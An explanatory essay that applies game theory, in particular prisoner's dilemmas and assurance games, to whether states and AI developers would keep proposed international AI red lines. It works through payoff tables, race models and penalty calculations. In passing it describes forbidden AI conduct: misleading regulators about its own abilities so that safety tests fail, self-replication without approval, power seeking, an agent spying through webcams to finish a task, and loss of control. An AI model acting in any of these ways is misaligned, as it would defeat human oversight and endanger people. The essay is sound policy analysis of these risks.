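# Assurance Games and Prisoner's Dilemmas as Models of Compliance with AI Red Lines

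## Red lines and the games used to describe them

AI red lines are proposed international bans on AI behaviors and uses that proponents consider too dangerous to allow under any circumstances. Common candidates include AI systems copying themselves without permission, helping to build weapons of mass destruction, and deceiving people. No world authority can impose such rules on the states and companies that build advanced AI, so much of the debate is about whether a government or developer that agreed to a red line would keep to it. Two models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, lead to different answers. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by crossing the line whatever its rival does, whereas in an assurance game, each side prefers to hold back as long as its rival does too.

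### What the proposals forbid

Most discussion starts from two texts. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) bring together senior AI scientists from China and the West, and their March 2024 meeting in Beijing produced the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It sets five red lines, on autonomous replication or improvement, power seeking, assisting weapon development, cyberattacks and deception. On the second day, the scientists presented the list to senior Chinese officials. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* reports that the officials responded with enthusiasm, which falls well short of a commitment.

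The Global Call for AI Red Lines followed in September 2025, during the UN General Assembly. Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, run the campaign. Its signatories, who include former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urge governments to agree on red lines with "robust enforcement mechanisms" by the end of 2026. The organisers offer examples of red lines but don't endorse any particular one, and they leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

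| Prohibition | IDAIS | Global Call for AI Red Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | No AI system may have the ability to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance" | No developing or deploying systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization" |
| Weapons | No AI system should "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" | No deploying systems that "facilitate the development of weapons of mass destruction" |
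| Deception | No AI system may have the ability to keep misleading "its designers or regulators" about how likely or able it is to cross the other lines | No using or deploying systems that "deceive users into believing they are interacting with a human" |

The deception entries have little in common. The Beijing wording protects the other red lines, since a system that can mislead regulators about its own abilities defeats the tests that the rest of the list depends on. The Global Call's wording protects ordinary users from mistaking a chatbot for a person. The self-replication entries are closer, though the Beijing scientists made their ban wider by also counting the creation of new systems "of similar or greater abilities" as replication. Experts at a December 2025 meeting in London noted that AI systems already help to train and improve other AI systems (The Future Society, *Defining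 and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, 2026), so the ban's reach depends heavily on how much approval and assistance a human has to give. On weapons, the Global Call's example covers only deployment, so a developer could build a dangerous model and study it in-house without breaking the rule.

Red lines can restrict what an AI system does or what people do with it. In the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), the computer scientist Stuart Russell and colleagues define an unacceptable behaviour as an action that a system must not take even to fulfil a legitimate request. For example, an AI agent must not spy through webcams, however much that would help it finish a task. An unacceptable use is a misuse by a human. Regulators would typically police uses as they police other human conduct, with penalties afterwards. For behaviours, they could also set design requirements before release.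 The same harm can be classified either way. *AI red lines* lists impersonating a human as a behaviour, while the Global Call's organisers list it as a use.

The wording of a red line also affects how easily anyone can tell whether a party has crossed it. Russell and colleagues concede that a ban on weapons advice is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. A ban on self-replication is easier to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out that self-replication involves identifiable actions and outcomes.

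For both kinds of red line, the party that complies with or crosses the line is a developer or a state. An AI system that copies itself across the internet has broken a behavioural red line, but the choice that matters for an agreement came earlier, when a company built or released a system able to do that, or a government allowed the company to.

### The payoff table

Suppose two players, say two rival developers, each decide once whether to comply with a red line or cross it, and neither sees the other's choice before making its own. There are four possible outcomes. A player's payoff is a number for how much it values an outcome all told, with profit, security and the risk of disaster counted in. Four letters cover one player's payoffs:

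| | The other complies | The other crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **Player complies** | R (reward) | S (sucker's payoff) |
| **Player crosses** | T (temptation) | P (punishment) |

A prisoner's dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S. The name comes from a story about two suspects. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) retells it for students of international politics. If both suspects stay silent, both get a light sentence. If only one informs on the other, the informer goes free and the silent one gets a very heavy sentence. If both inform, both get a moderate sentence. Each does better by informing, whatever the other does, so both inform and end up worse off than if both had stayed silent.

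Setting T, R, P and S at 4, 3, 2 and 1 gives the following table, with A's payoff first in each cell:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A crosses** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Game theorists predict what the players will do by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only its own choice. To find one, they check each cell of the payoff table in turn.

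- Both comply (3, 3): A can move from 3 to 4 by crossing, and so can B. This is not an equilibrium.
- A complies and B crosses (1, 4): A can move from 1 to 2 by crossing as well. Not an equilibrium, and nor is the mirror-image cell, where B has the same reason to move.
- Both cross (2, 2): a player that switches to complying drops from 2 to 1. Neither wants to move, so this is an equilibrium, and the only one.

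An assurance game needs R > T, R > P and P > S. Here R is 4, T is 3, P is 2 and S is 1:

| Assurance game | B complies | B crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A crosses** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

- Both comply (4, 4): a player that crosses drops from 4 to 3. This is an equilibrium.
- A complies and B crosses (1, 3): A would gain by crossing (from 1 to 2), and B would gain by complying (from 3 to 4). Not an equilibrium, and the mirror-image cell fails in the same way.
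- Both cross (2, 2): a player that complies alone drops from 2 to 1. This is an equilibrium too, although both players like it less than mutual compliance.

The two tables differ only in the order of T and R. In both games, a player that expects its rival to cross a line does best to cross it too, so a developer's crossing is poor evidence of which game it is playing. It might have crossed to gain an advantage or because it feared its rival would cross. The players' payoffs may also differ. One state may face a prisoner's dilemma while its rival would prefer to comply if it could rely on the first state to do the same.

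Two further games lie at the extremes. In harmony, each player does best by complying, whatever the other does. In deadlock, each does best by crossing, whatever the other does, and both prefer mutual crossing to mutual compliance. Theorists give these games little attention because the outcome follows at once from the payoffs, but Oye relays a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner that analysts turn to the more interesting games too quickly. An analyst who sees conflict should consider deadlock before asking why the parties missed a shared interest, and one who sees cooperation should consider harmony before crediting them with resisting temptation. The same advice applies to red lines, because a company that refrains from something it never wanted to do has not shown that it would keep a promise it had reason to break.

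### From Rousseau's hunters to states

The assurance game is also called the stag hunt, after a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's 1755 discourse on the origin of inequality. In the passage, a group of early humans hunts a deer, and each man knows he must stay at his post. But if a hare comes within reach, he chases it without scruple and cares little that his companions lose the deer. Rousseau's hunters fail because they hardly think about tomorrow. In the modern version, the hunters think ahead and all prefer the deer to a hare, so a hunter leaves his post only because he doubts that the others will stay at theirs.

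Waltz (1959), in *Man, the State, and War*, had borrowed the parable to show how hard it is for states to realise common interests with no authority above them. But the work that made the game a standard tool for studying states is Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, which sets the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma side by side as payoff tables. For Jervis the stag is disarmament. States like best to disarm together; next, to stay armed while others disarm; then an arms race with a high risk of war; and least of all to be disarmed among armed neighbours. In the letters above that is R > T > P > S. (Whether T beats P is a detail. The game keeps its two equilibria either way.)

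Every state gets its first choice if all cooperate, but Jervis argues that states can still defect because suspicion is self-reinforcing. A hunter may fear that a companion has misunderstood the plan, cannot resist a rabbit, or distrusts a third member of the group. If he voices the fear, the others have more reason to expect him to defect, and so more reason to defect themselves. States also have problems that hunters lack. A government cannot bind its successors, so even a sincere partner may change its mind later. And many of the steps a state takes for its own safety make others less safe, which is the "security dilemma" of Jervis's title.

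In Jervis's account, the prisoner's dilemma differs because it adds an offensive motive to the defensive one. A player may defect out of fear or to exploit a partner who cooperates.

### Confidence or changed payoffs

In the assurance game above, A's best choice depends on how likely B is to comply, while in the prisoner's dilemma it does not. Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will comply. In the assurance game, complying is worth 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, to A on average, and crossing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p, so complying is better whenever p is above one half. In the prisoner's dilemma, complying is worth 1 + 2p and crossing is worth 2 + 2p, so crossing is better by 1 at every value of p, even when A is certain that B will comply.

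So the players in an assurance game need assurance, which is evidence that gives each of them enough confidence that the others will comply. How much confidence they need depends on the payoffs. Jervis observes that a hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to chase the rabbit even if he trusts his companions a great deal, and the same goes for a state that could not survive being the only one to hold back. Theorists study this pull towards the safer choice as risk dominance. Once the players have that confidence, the agreement is self-enforcing, meaning that each party wants to keep it without outside punishment as long as it expects the others to keep it.

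In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, trust of this sort does not help, and the parties need enforcement through penalties or rewards that remove the incentive to cross. Suppose a treaty body can impose a loss of 1.5 on any party that crosses while the other complies. T falls from 4 to 2.5, below the 3 that each party gets from mutual compliance. P and S do not change, so the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. If the penalty applies to every crossing, including one in response to a rival's, P also falls, from 2 to 0.5. That is less than the 1 a player gets for complying alone, so the result is a harmony game. With real stakes, the gap between T and R could be far larger than any fine, but the example shows that enforcement does not have to make compliance attractive in every case. It can be enough to remove the gain from cheating on a partner who complies, so that parties who trust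 each other to comply have reason to do so themselves.

Jervis's list of what helps states cooperate includes both remedies. Cooperation becomes more likely if the payoff rises for mutual restraint (R) or for being exploited (S), or falls for exploiting others (T) or for mutual defection (P). It also becomes more likely, without any change in payoffs, if each side comes to expect that the other will cooperate.

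The red-line proposals include both coordination and penalties, without choosing between the two models. The Beijing scientists called red lines "an international coordination mechanism", which describes a solution to an assurance game. They also wanted access to global markets to depend on domestic rules that pass an international audit, which is a penalty for non-compliance. The Global Call's organisers argue that even rival governments share an interest in avoiding disasters that cross borders, but they also ask for national regulators with the power to punish violations severely. Verification has a place in either model. The Future Society reports that many of the experts at the London meeting thought red lines would be purely symbolic without it. Inspection gives the parties in an assurance game grounds for confidence in each other, and in a prisoner's dilemma it identifies violators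 so that they can be penalised.

The assurance argument also uses the terms "common knowledge" and "focal point". Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Two governments could each prefer mutual restraint, and each could learn of the other's preference through spies, yet both could still cross the red line. If neither knows that its rival has found out, each may expect the rival to cross out of fear, and so cross first. A public declaration that both leaders sign in front of each other is meant to make their preferences common knowledge. A focal point is an outcome that players expect each other to choose because it stands out from the alternatives. "No system may copy itself without human approval" might be one. A rule that permitted some number of unapproved copies would leave each side guessing which number the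 other had in mind.

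## The view that crossing a red line pays

Most writers who see a prisoner's dilemma here are describing the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most mental work, or to superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Their argument bears directly on at least one red line, the Beijing scientists' ban on autonomous improvement. That ban would forbid an "intelligence explosion", the fast route to superintelligence, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help.

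### A private prize and a shared danger

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for this view in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive economic and military advantage, and calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also see that falling a few months behind could leave it behind permanently. Each side would therefore be tempted to break out of an agreement, and would know that the other was too.

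Supporters of treaties often reply that nuclear rivals have held back for decades. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay that disputes Aschenbrenner's conclusion, quotes a response from another sceptic, Hunter Ash. Ash argues that a state can build nuclear weapons without using them, and its rival holds back for fear of retaliation. But on the safety camp's own view of AGI, building it is the same act as using it. A state that has kept its promise has nothing to retaliate with, and if the rival's secret project turns out well, the rival has won. Ash concludes that deterrence works only for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe well above 50%.

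Opponents of AI restrictions in Washington also argue that restraint by one side would not remove the danger. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, objected in *Sanders-Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation and Competitiveness* (2026) that a US ban would give China a strategic advantage "without eliminating the underlying risks". According to this marginal-risk argument, if a rival is going to run the risk anyway, a country should weigh only the risk it would add, which may be small. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), another think tank, had opposed a much milder proposal, a six-month freeze on AI development, in *Stop the AI Pause* (2023). It argued that a halt would help authoritarian rivals, and noted that the Soviet Union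 had ignored the treaty against biological weapons.

These arguments don't all support the same model. The marginal-risk argument and the fear of being left behind by a rival that is already racing show only that crossing is better than complying when the rival also crosses, which is equally true in an assurance game. "China will build it anyway" is a reason for the United States not to stop alone. Whether the United States would keep to a pact that China was keeping depends on what it would gain by crossing alone. Aschenbrenner's claim about decisive advantage is relevant to that question, because a state that crosses alone gets the advantage without having to race for it.

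The precedents also offer weak evidence for this view. If Soviet leaders believed that the Americans had given up biological weapons and continued their own program anyway, they were behaving like players in a prisoner's dilemma. On trade, the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) contends that China has consistently taken the benefits of agreements while using its national power to block enforcement against it. If so, China has exploited partners who comply. But cheating on a trade agreement doesn't expose the cheating state to catastrophe, and the whole argument for red lines is that crossing them might.

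### How competition wears down safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the founding model of how a race can make developers careless about a danger they all share. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, with every value equally likely, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

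A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e = 1, it fears losing the race so much that it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team trims its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. On the other side of the ledger, with n teams it had a 1/n chance of winning anyway, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of ε. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that figure comes to more than 1. With μ set at 1, the chance of disaster is as follows:

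| | Full enmity (e = 1) | Half enmity (e = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| **Two teams** | 50% | 0% |
| **Five teams** | 80% | 60% |

The two-team race at full enmity has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each team could expect a payoff of 0.5 if both took every precaution, but gets only 0.25 at the equilibrium. Yet if one team takes every precaution, the other does best to cut its own safety to about 0.82, which raises its expected payoff to 0.54. So in this case a team gains by crossing the line when its rival complies, which the marginal-risk argument alone could not show. At half enmity, both teams take every precaution without any treaty. The model leaves out the possibility that no team builds the AI, which matters for red lines. It is therefore more informative about rules on how carefully to build than about a ban on building.

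Information also raises the danger. For the two hostile teams, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each learns its own capability, and stays at 67% if each also learns the other's. A team that finds out it is weak gambles to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay ahead. In the model, the risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but the other results have exceptions. For example, when enmity is low and capability matters little, publishing everyone's capability can be safer than letting each team know only its own. Extra teams can lower the risk if each knows only its own capability and capability matters a lot, because a weak team that gambles is then less likely to come first.

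*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide a limited budget between speed and safety. If the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI becomes more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives. Firms expect to gain from achieving AGI until the market reaches a critical size, beyond which its expected value is negative but they race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well take part and hope to win. This is the marginal-risk argument again, and it still assumes that the others are racing.

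In the model, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, if one firm can credibly commit to a slower and safer path, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In a two-choice prisoner's dilemma, a firm's best move is the same whether or not its rival slows down, so that game may understate how much firms respond to each other. The model also helps explain why AI executives call for regulation while spending billions on the race, since a firm that would lose out by slowing down alone may still want a rule that slows everyone. Restricting computing power could backfire, however, because when there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer by letting each firm invest in safety as well as speed.

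Between states, crossing a red line could include attacking the other side's programme. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation, models the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma, so this first result is little evidence that the dilemma is real. The later versions of the model are more informative. Root adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might produce, then repeated play, then pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the rivalry less stable, although repeated play is more often used as an argument for cooperation. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds the accumulating risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation.

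### The developer who would die too

The main objection to this view is that a developer who causes a global catastrophe is among its victims, whereas a factory owner who pollutes a river may never drink from it. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, holds that a country that understood the threat would have no incentive to rush ahead, and would want to sign a treaty and help enforce it out of fear for its own people's lives.

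Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, replies with a model in which both players fully account for their own losses in a catastrophe and still race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, building the AI costs 10, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 500 for each side. The side that deploys first expects 90 − 50 − 10 = 30. The side that waits gets no prize but still bears the risk, so it expects −50, which is 80 less. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead, the first side expects −20 and the other −100, and the gap is still 80. The gap doesn't change because the expected loss from a catastrophe is the same for both sides. Tan calls this the "cancellation effect", and uses "suicide region" for the conditions in which a player deploys first even though it expects a net loss from doing so. An essay published by the Lowy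 Institute, an Australian think tank, places Washington and Beijing in this region now, on the grounds that both know the technology is unsafe but fear the other getting it first even more.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the first player doesn't. Tan makes this assumption openly, treating the opponent's acceleration as the default in a race already under way. For an agreement, the comparison that matters is with a world in which neither deploys. If that is worth 0 to each side, and if both have an equal chance of coming first when both race, the example gives these payoffs:

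| Cost of catastrophe to each side | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 0 | −10 | −50 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 1,000 | −20 | 0 | −60 | −100 | Assurance game |

In the first row, the reply to the objection succeeds. The lone developer counts its own death in full and still comes out 30 ahead, because it keeps the whole prize while half of the expected damage falls on its rival. Together the two sides lose 20. In the second row, the objection holds. Each side would still race a rival that was racing, but neither would break a pact that it trusted the other to keep. By these payoffs, a treaty could sustain itself in the suicide region. Tan notes that a RAND model of the choice before a race begins finds a similar switch. Which game developers are playing therefore depends on how large they think the danger is compared with the prize, and not just on the fact that they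 would die too.

Fear of catastrophe can speed a developer up if it believes that its own work is safer than its rival's. Suppose the developer in the first row thinks its rival's AI has only an 80% chance of being safe. Letting the rival go first now looks worse by 50, or by 100 if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000. Tan calls this difference the "saviour premium" and finds the reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI. The premium, too, exists only while the developer expects its rival to go ahead.

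### What a penalty has to do

If the prize does outweigh the danger for each player, an agreement needs penalties large enough to deter a violator who may well escape detection. Suppose that inspectors catch a violator with probability d, and that a violator they catch loses F. Crossing against a rival that complies is then worth T − dF on average, while complying is worth R. So complying is the better reply only if

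dF > T − R

If a party gains 10 by being the only one to cross the red line, and inspectors catch one violator in four, the penalty must be above 40 to deter it. If inspectors catch one in twenty, the penalty must be above 200.

If the rival crosses, crossing is worth P − dF and complying is worth S. The expected penalty, dF, must therefore also exceed P − S for compliance to be best whatever the rival does. The next table starts from a prisoner's dilemma with T = 40, R = 30, P = 20 and S = 0, and keeps the one-in-four chance of detection. It shows T and P after subtracting the expected penalty.

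| Penalty F | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60 | 25 | 30 | 5 | 0 | Assurance game |
| 100 | 15 | 30 | −5 | 0 | Harmony game |

Here any penalty between 40 and 80 produces an assurance game, and anything above 80 makes compliance the best choice in every case. (If P − S were smaller than T − R, a penalty large enough for the first purpose would serve for the second as well.)

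If a penalty only just passes the first test, a party needs to be very sure of its rival before it complies. If p is again a party's estimate of the chance that its rival will comply, complying has the higher expected payoff when dF is greater than p(T − R) + (1 − p)(P − S), the average of the two gains from crossing, weighted by how likely each situation is. In the example, a party must be more than 90% sure of its rival if the penalty is 44, but only more than 50% sure if it is 60. Raising the penalty therefore helps even after the game has stopped being a prisoner's dilemma, because it makes complying worthwhile for parties that are less sure of their rivals.

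In practice, d is the chance that a violator is both caught and punished. If the National Institute for Public Policy is right about China's record on trade, better inspection would raise that chance by less than it seems to. Inspection can also affect how much states hurry. When monitoring confirms that a rival is years from a dangerous system, it removes the reason to rush. But Tan expects the reverse when the rival is about to succeed, because a lagging state that sees this may rush out an unsafe system of its own.

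The penalty also has to be collected in time. Nobody can enforce a fine after a catastrophe that kills everyone, and a state that has won decisive dominance may be beyond punishment. Tan proposes that developers give an independent custodian a large deposit before they deploy, and lose it if they deploy without a safety certificate, even if nothing goes wrong. The liability would have to be twice one side's loss from the catastrophe to make a developer as cautious as the two sides' joint interest requires. Tan concedes that no company or state could post that much. A smaller deposit would still discourage some unsafe deployments, though a developer might reasonably forfeit even a very large one for total dominance.

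The alternative is to shrink T by sharing the prize. Tan borrows the idea of a windfall clause, a binding promise that whoever gets AGI first will share part of the proceeds. With an even split, neither side would gain from getting AGI first. In the example where a catastrophe means a loss of 500, the loser's share must be about 45% under Tan's formula. This promise needs enforcing too, and it falls due when the winner is strongest.

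## The view that mutual restraint serves each side

Penalties and windfall clauses matter only if a state would gain by breaking a pact that its rival was keeping. Several writers argue that it would not, at least in the case of superintelligence. They think a state that races to build superintelligence endangers itself even when nobody is racing against it, so each side does best if neither builds it.

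Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts made an early version of this case in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Grace wrote that much coordination is easier than cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma, where every party is always tempted to defect, though people tend to picture it that way. The whole world avoids eating sand, because eating it is in almost nobody's interest and people know this. Similarly, if some kind of AI would do its own makers far more harm than good, there is no strong economic incentive to build it, which makes the situation a harmony game in the terms used here.

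Grace's 2023 essay in Time magazine, *AI Is Not an Arms Race*, describes something closer to an assurance game. Grace argues that one side can win a classic arms race by getting ahead, but with AI the winner may be the AI itself. The essay compares developers to a crowd on thin ice who can all reach riches on the far shore by stepping carefully, while anyone who sprints may drop the whole crowd into the water. One of them is still tempted to sprint, because someone else might do so less carefully. Grace did not claim to have settled which game this is, since that depends, among other things, on how much safety a slower pace adds and whether coming second is a small loss or a disaster. A restatement from April 2026, *AI as a Trojan horse race*, makes the similarly guarded claim that going fast is "not clearly good, even selfishly".

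### A race that endangers the racer

Katzke and Futerman (2024) make the fullest argument for this view in *The Manhattan Trap*. They borrow two premises from Aschenbrenner and others who want the United States to race. One is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman don't defend these premises but ask what else would follow if both were true.

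Superintelligence would give a state a decisive advantage only if it increased military power suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual increase or intervene to stop it. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence. These conditions create three dangers, and a state would have to avoid all of them to win.

The earliest danger of a race is war. A nuclear power that expected a rival's superintelligence project to undermine its deterrent would have reason to attack the rival's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping to keep the war small. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a racing state might avoid this. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence means, but then they wouldn't be racing, and there would be no reason to race them. It might work in secret, but a project of this size would be hard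 to hide, and even the Manhattan Project leaked to the Soviet Union. Or its rivals might not attack because they expected to win, which implies a race so close that nobody can spare time for safety. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, point out that adversaries might take extreme preventive action if they merely perceived American AI as a severe enough threat.

Even if the state avoids war, it may lose control of the system it builds. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is in general. But a system able to overwhelm any superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that made it. The sudden leap that makes the advantage decisive also leaves little time to learn how to control the system.

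A project that stayed under control would give a few people the same decisive advantage over their own country. Katzke and Futerman think this would make a coup far more likely to succeed, so an American project might end the democracy it was meant to defend.

They conclude that states face a "trust dilemma", another name for the assurance game, and give illustrative payoffs. These are one state's:

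| | The rival complies | The rival crosses |
|---|---|---|
| **State complies** | 10 (R) | 0 (S) |
| **State crosses** | 2 (T) | 1 (P) |

(The original table gives both players' payoffs. It matches the paper's text only if the column player's number comes first in each cell. In the usual order, with the row player first, it would describe a harmony game.)

The important figure is T, the payoff to a state that breaks a pact alone. The marginal-risk argument compares only P with S, but these dangers threaten the lone violator too. They don't all lower T in the same way, however. The risk of attack is a penalty that the rival imposes, and it deters a secret violator only if the rival is likely to find out in time. Katzke and Futerman come close to saying this when they suggest that the prospect of conflict "may be enforcement enough". Concentrated power is terrible for the citizens of a democracy,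 but a leader who expects to hold that power may count it as a benefit. The remaining danger, loss of control, would restrain even a secretive and power-hungry government, provided that the government thinks it likely enough.

### Two ways to change the order

*The Manhattan Trap* accepts that winning the race would bring a decisive advantage, but argues that it would also harm the winner. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach the same ordering of payoffs but are less sure that the advantage would be decisive. They start from the prisoner's dilemma that advocates of racing have in mind and revise its payoffs in three steps. The payoffs are given as numbers, but only their order matters.

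| Step | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing advocates' view | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Racing is more dangerous than they admit | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Borderline |
| Cooperation reduces the risks | 3 | 5 | 1 | 0 | Assurance game |

Much of the paper supports the first revision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several largely independent routes to catastrophe, including preventive war, misuse of AI that works as intended, and a gradual transfer of power to machines. Technical work that makes AI do what its designers intend would close only some of these routes. Closing the rest requires laws, treaties and institutions, and a race doesn't leave time to develop them. All this lowers P, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because a state that could get ahead of a complying rival would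 still want to, however bad a race may be for everyone.

The second revision lowers that temptation. Advanced AI might let a state dominate rivals that were far behind but not those only slightly behind, and a large lead is hard to open. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three, so a lagging state could steal the leader's models. It could also sabotage the leader's data centres. These obstacles to gaining a decisive lead bring T down to R, and the paper notes that racing is then no longer the dominant strategy. But racing still does exactly as well as complying if the rival complies, and better if the rival crosses the red line, so a state with any doubt about its rival would race.

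The result therefore depends on the last revision, in which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise R from 3 to 5. Their reason is that states that cooperate could research safety together, prevent misuse and agree on rules for safe development, with less risk of military escalation. This is plausible, but it only works if a state loses these gains when it cheats. If a violator could use the shared safety research in its own secret project, T would rise along with R. Some of the gains also come from enforceable agreements, so the table partly describes the game states would be in once a treaty was working, rather than the one in which they decide whether to have a treaty.

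*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) helps to explain why only some of these revisions change the game. The paper, written at OpenAI, is about companies that might neglect safety to release products sooner. Askell and colleagues say that five factors favour cooperation, and these are much the same as Jervis's: trust, a high R, a high S, a low T and a low P. Only a higher R or a lower T can turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The other three factors then make it easier for the players to reach the good equilibrium. Askell and colleagues observe that every adjustment that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but only some that solve a stag hunt would solve a prisoner's dilemma. They discuss some ordinary tools, such as legal liability. A company that must pay for the harm its product does has less to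 gain by rushing it out ahead of a careful competitor.

*The Manhattan Trap* and *Against racing to AGI* together cover decisive and small advantages. A medium-sized advantage is harder for both papers' arguments to address. A state might see a chance at a lead large enough to be worth cheating for, but gradual enough to control and too modest to provoke a war.

### What a truce is worth

Other writers put more weight on joint gains. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, argue that a race needs a prize that only one side can enjoy, whereas many people can use an AI model at once. In their stag hunt, the stag is partly the mutual profit from developing AI commercially and partly the avoidance of military mistakes, such as escalation when one side overestimates the threat from the other. These gains make mutual restraint better for each side than mutual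 defection (R > P), but that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Advocates of racing are also concerned with a different prize, military dominance, which two rivals cannot both enjoy. Trade could still help to make the game an assurance game if a state that crossed a red line would lose its trading partner, because the gains from trade would then count towards R but not towards T, the payoff from defecting alone.

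Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that the United States and China have more reason to call a truce the closer their AI capabilities are. They wrote after a Chinese company released a model that rivalled some of the best American ones. They compare the situation to a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner nine and a half miles ahead might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

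But suppose that the runners cancel the race and one of them then secretly runs the course. If the rules still apply, he collects the $50 million, which makes the footrace a prisoner's dilemma. Askell and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of close competition, which they expect to make cooperation harder because it makes betrayal more rewarding. Both views can be right, because when rivals are level, each has more to fear from an open race and more to gain from a secret head start. Goldstein and Salib recognise that each country would worry about secret racing, and they propose a joint US-Chinese laboratory that stays at the frontier, so that both countries get the most powerful systems at the same time. If the laboratory worked, it would reduce T, since a secret project would have to overtake the shared one to gain anything.

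Mutual restraint may also be worth much more to one side than to the other. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place, and that the United States must therefore be ready to threaten to throttle trade. A freeze that preserves an American lead may give the United States a high payoff from mutual restraint (R) and China a low one. The game is an assurance game only if both sides prefer keeping the terms on offer to breaking them.

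Martin and Kelly (2026) make the most recent statement of the general case, and one of the most confident, in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*. They hold that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is the rational choice for each state. But no state can choose it alone, so even on this view each side needs assurance that the other will show restraint too.

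### How sure each side has to be

Under the payoffs in *The Manhattan Trap*, a state doesn't need to be very sure that its rival will comply. If p is again its estimate of the chance that the rival will comply, complying is worth 10p and crossing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + p, so complying is better whenever p is above one in nine. Katzke and Futerman therefore call for verification but don't require it to be perfect. Intelligence agencies could spot the huge data centres that a superintelligence project would require, and whistleblowers, outside auditors and monitoring built into chips could fill some of the gaps. Katzke and Futerman concede that verification would get harder if developers learned to train such systems at many scattered sites or with far less computing power.

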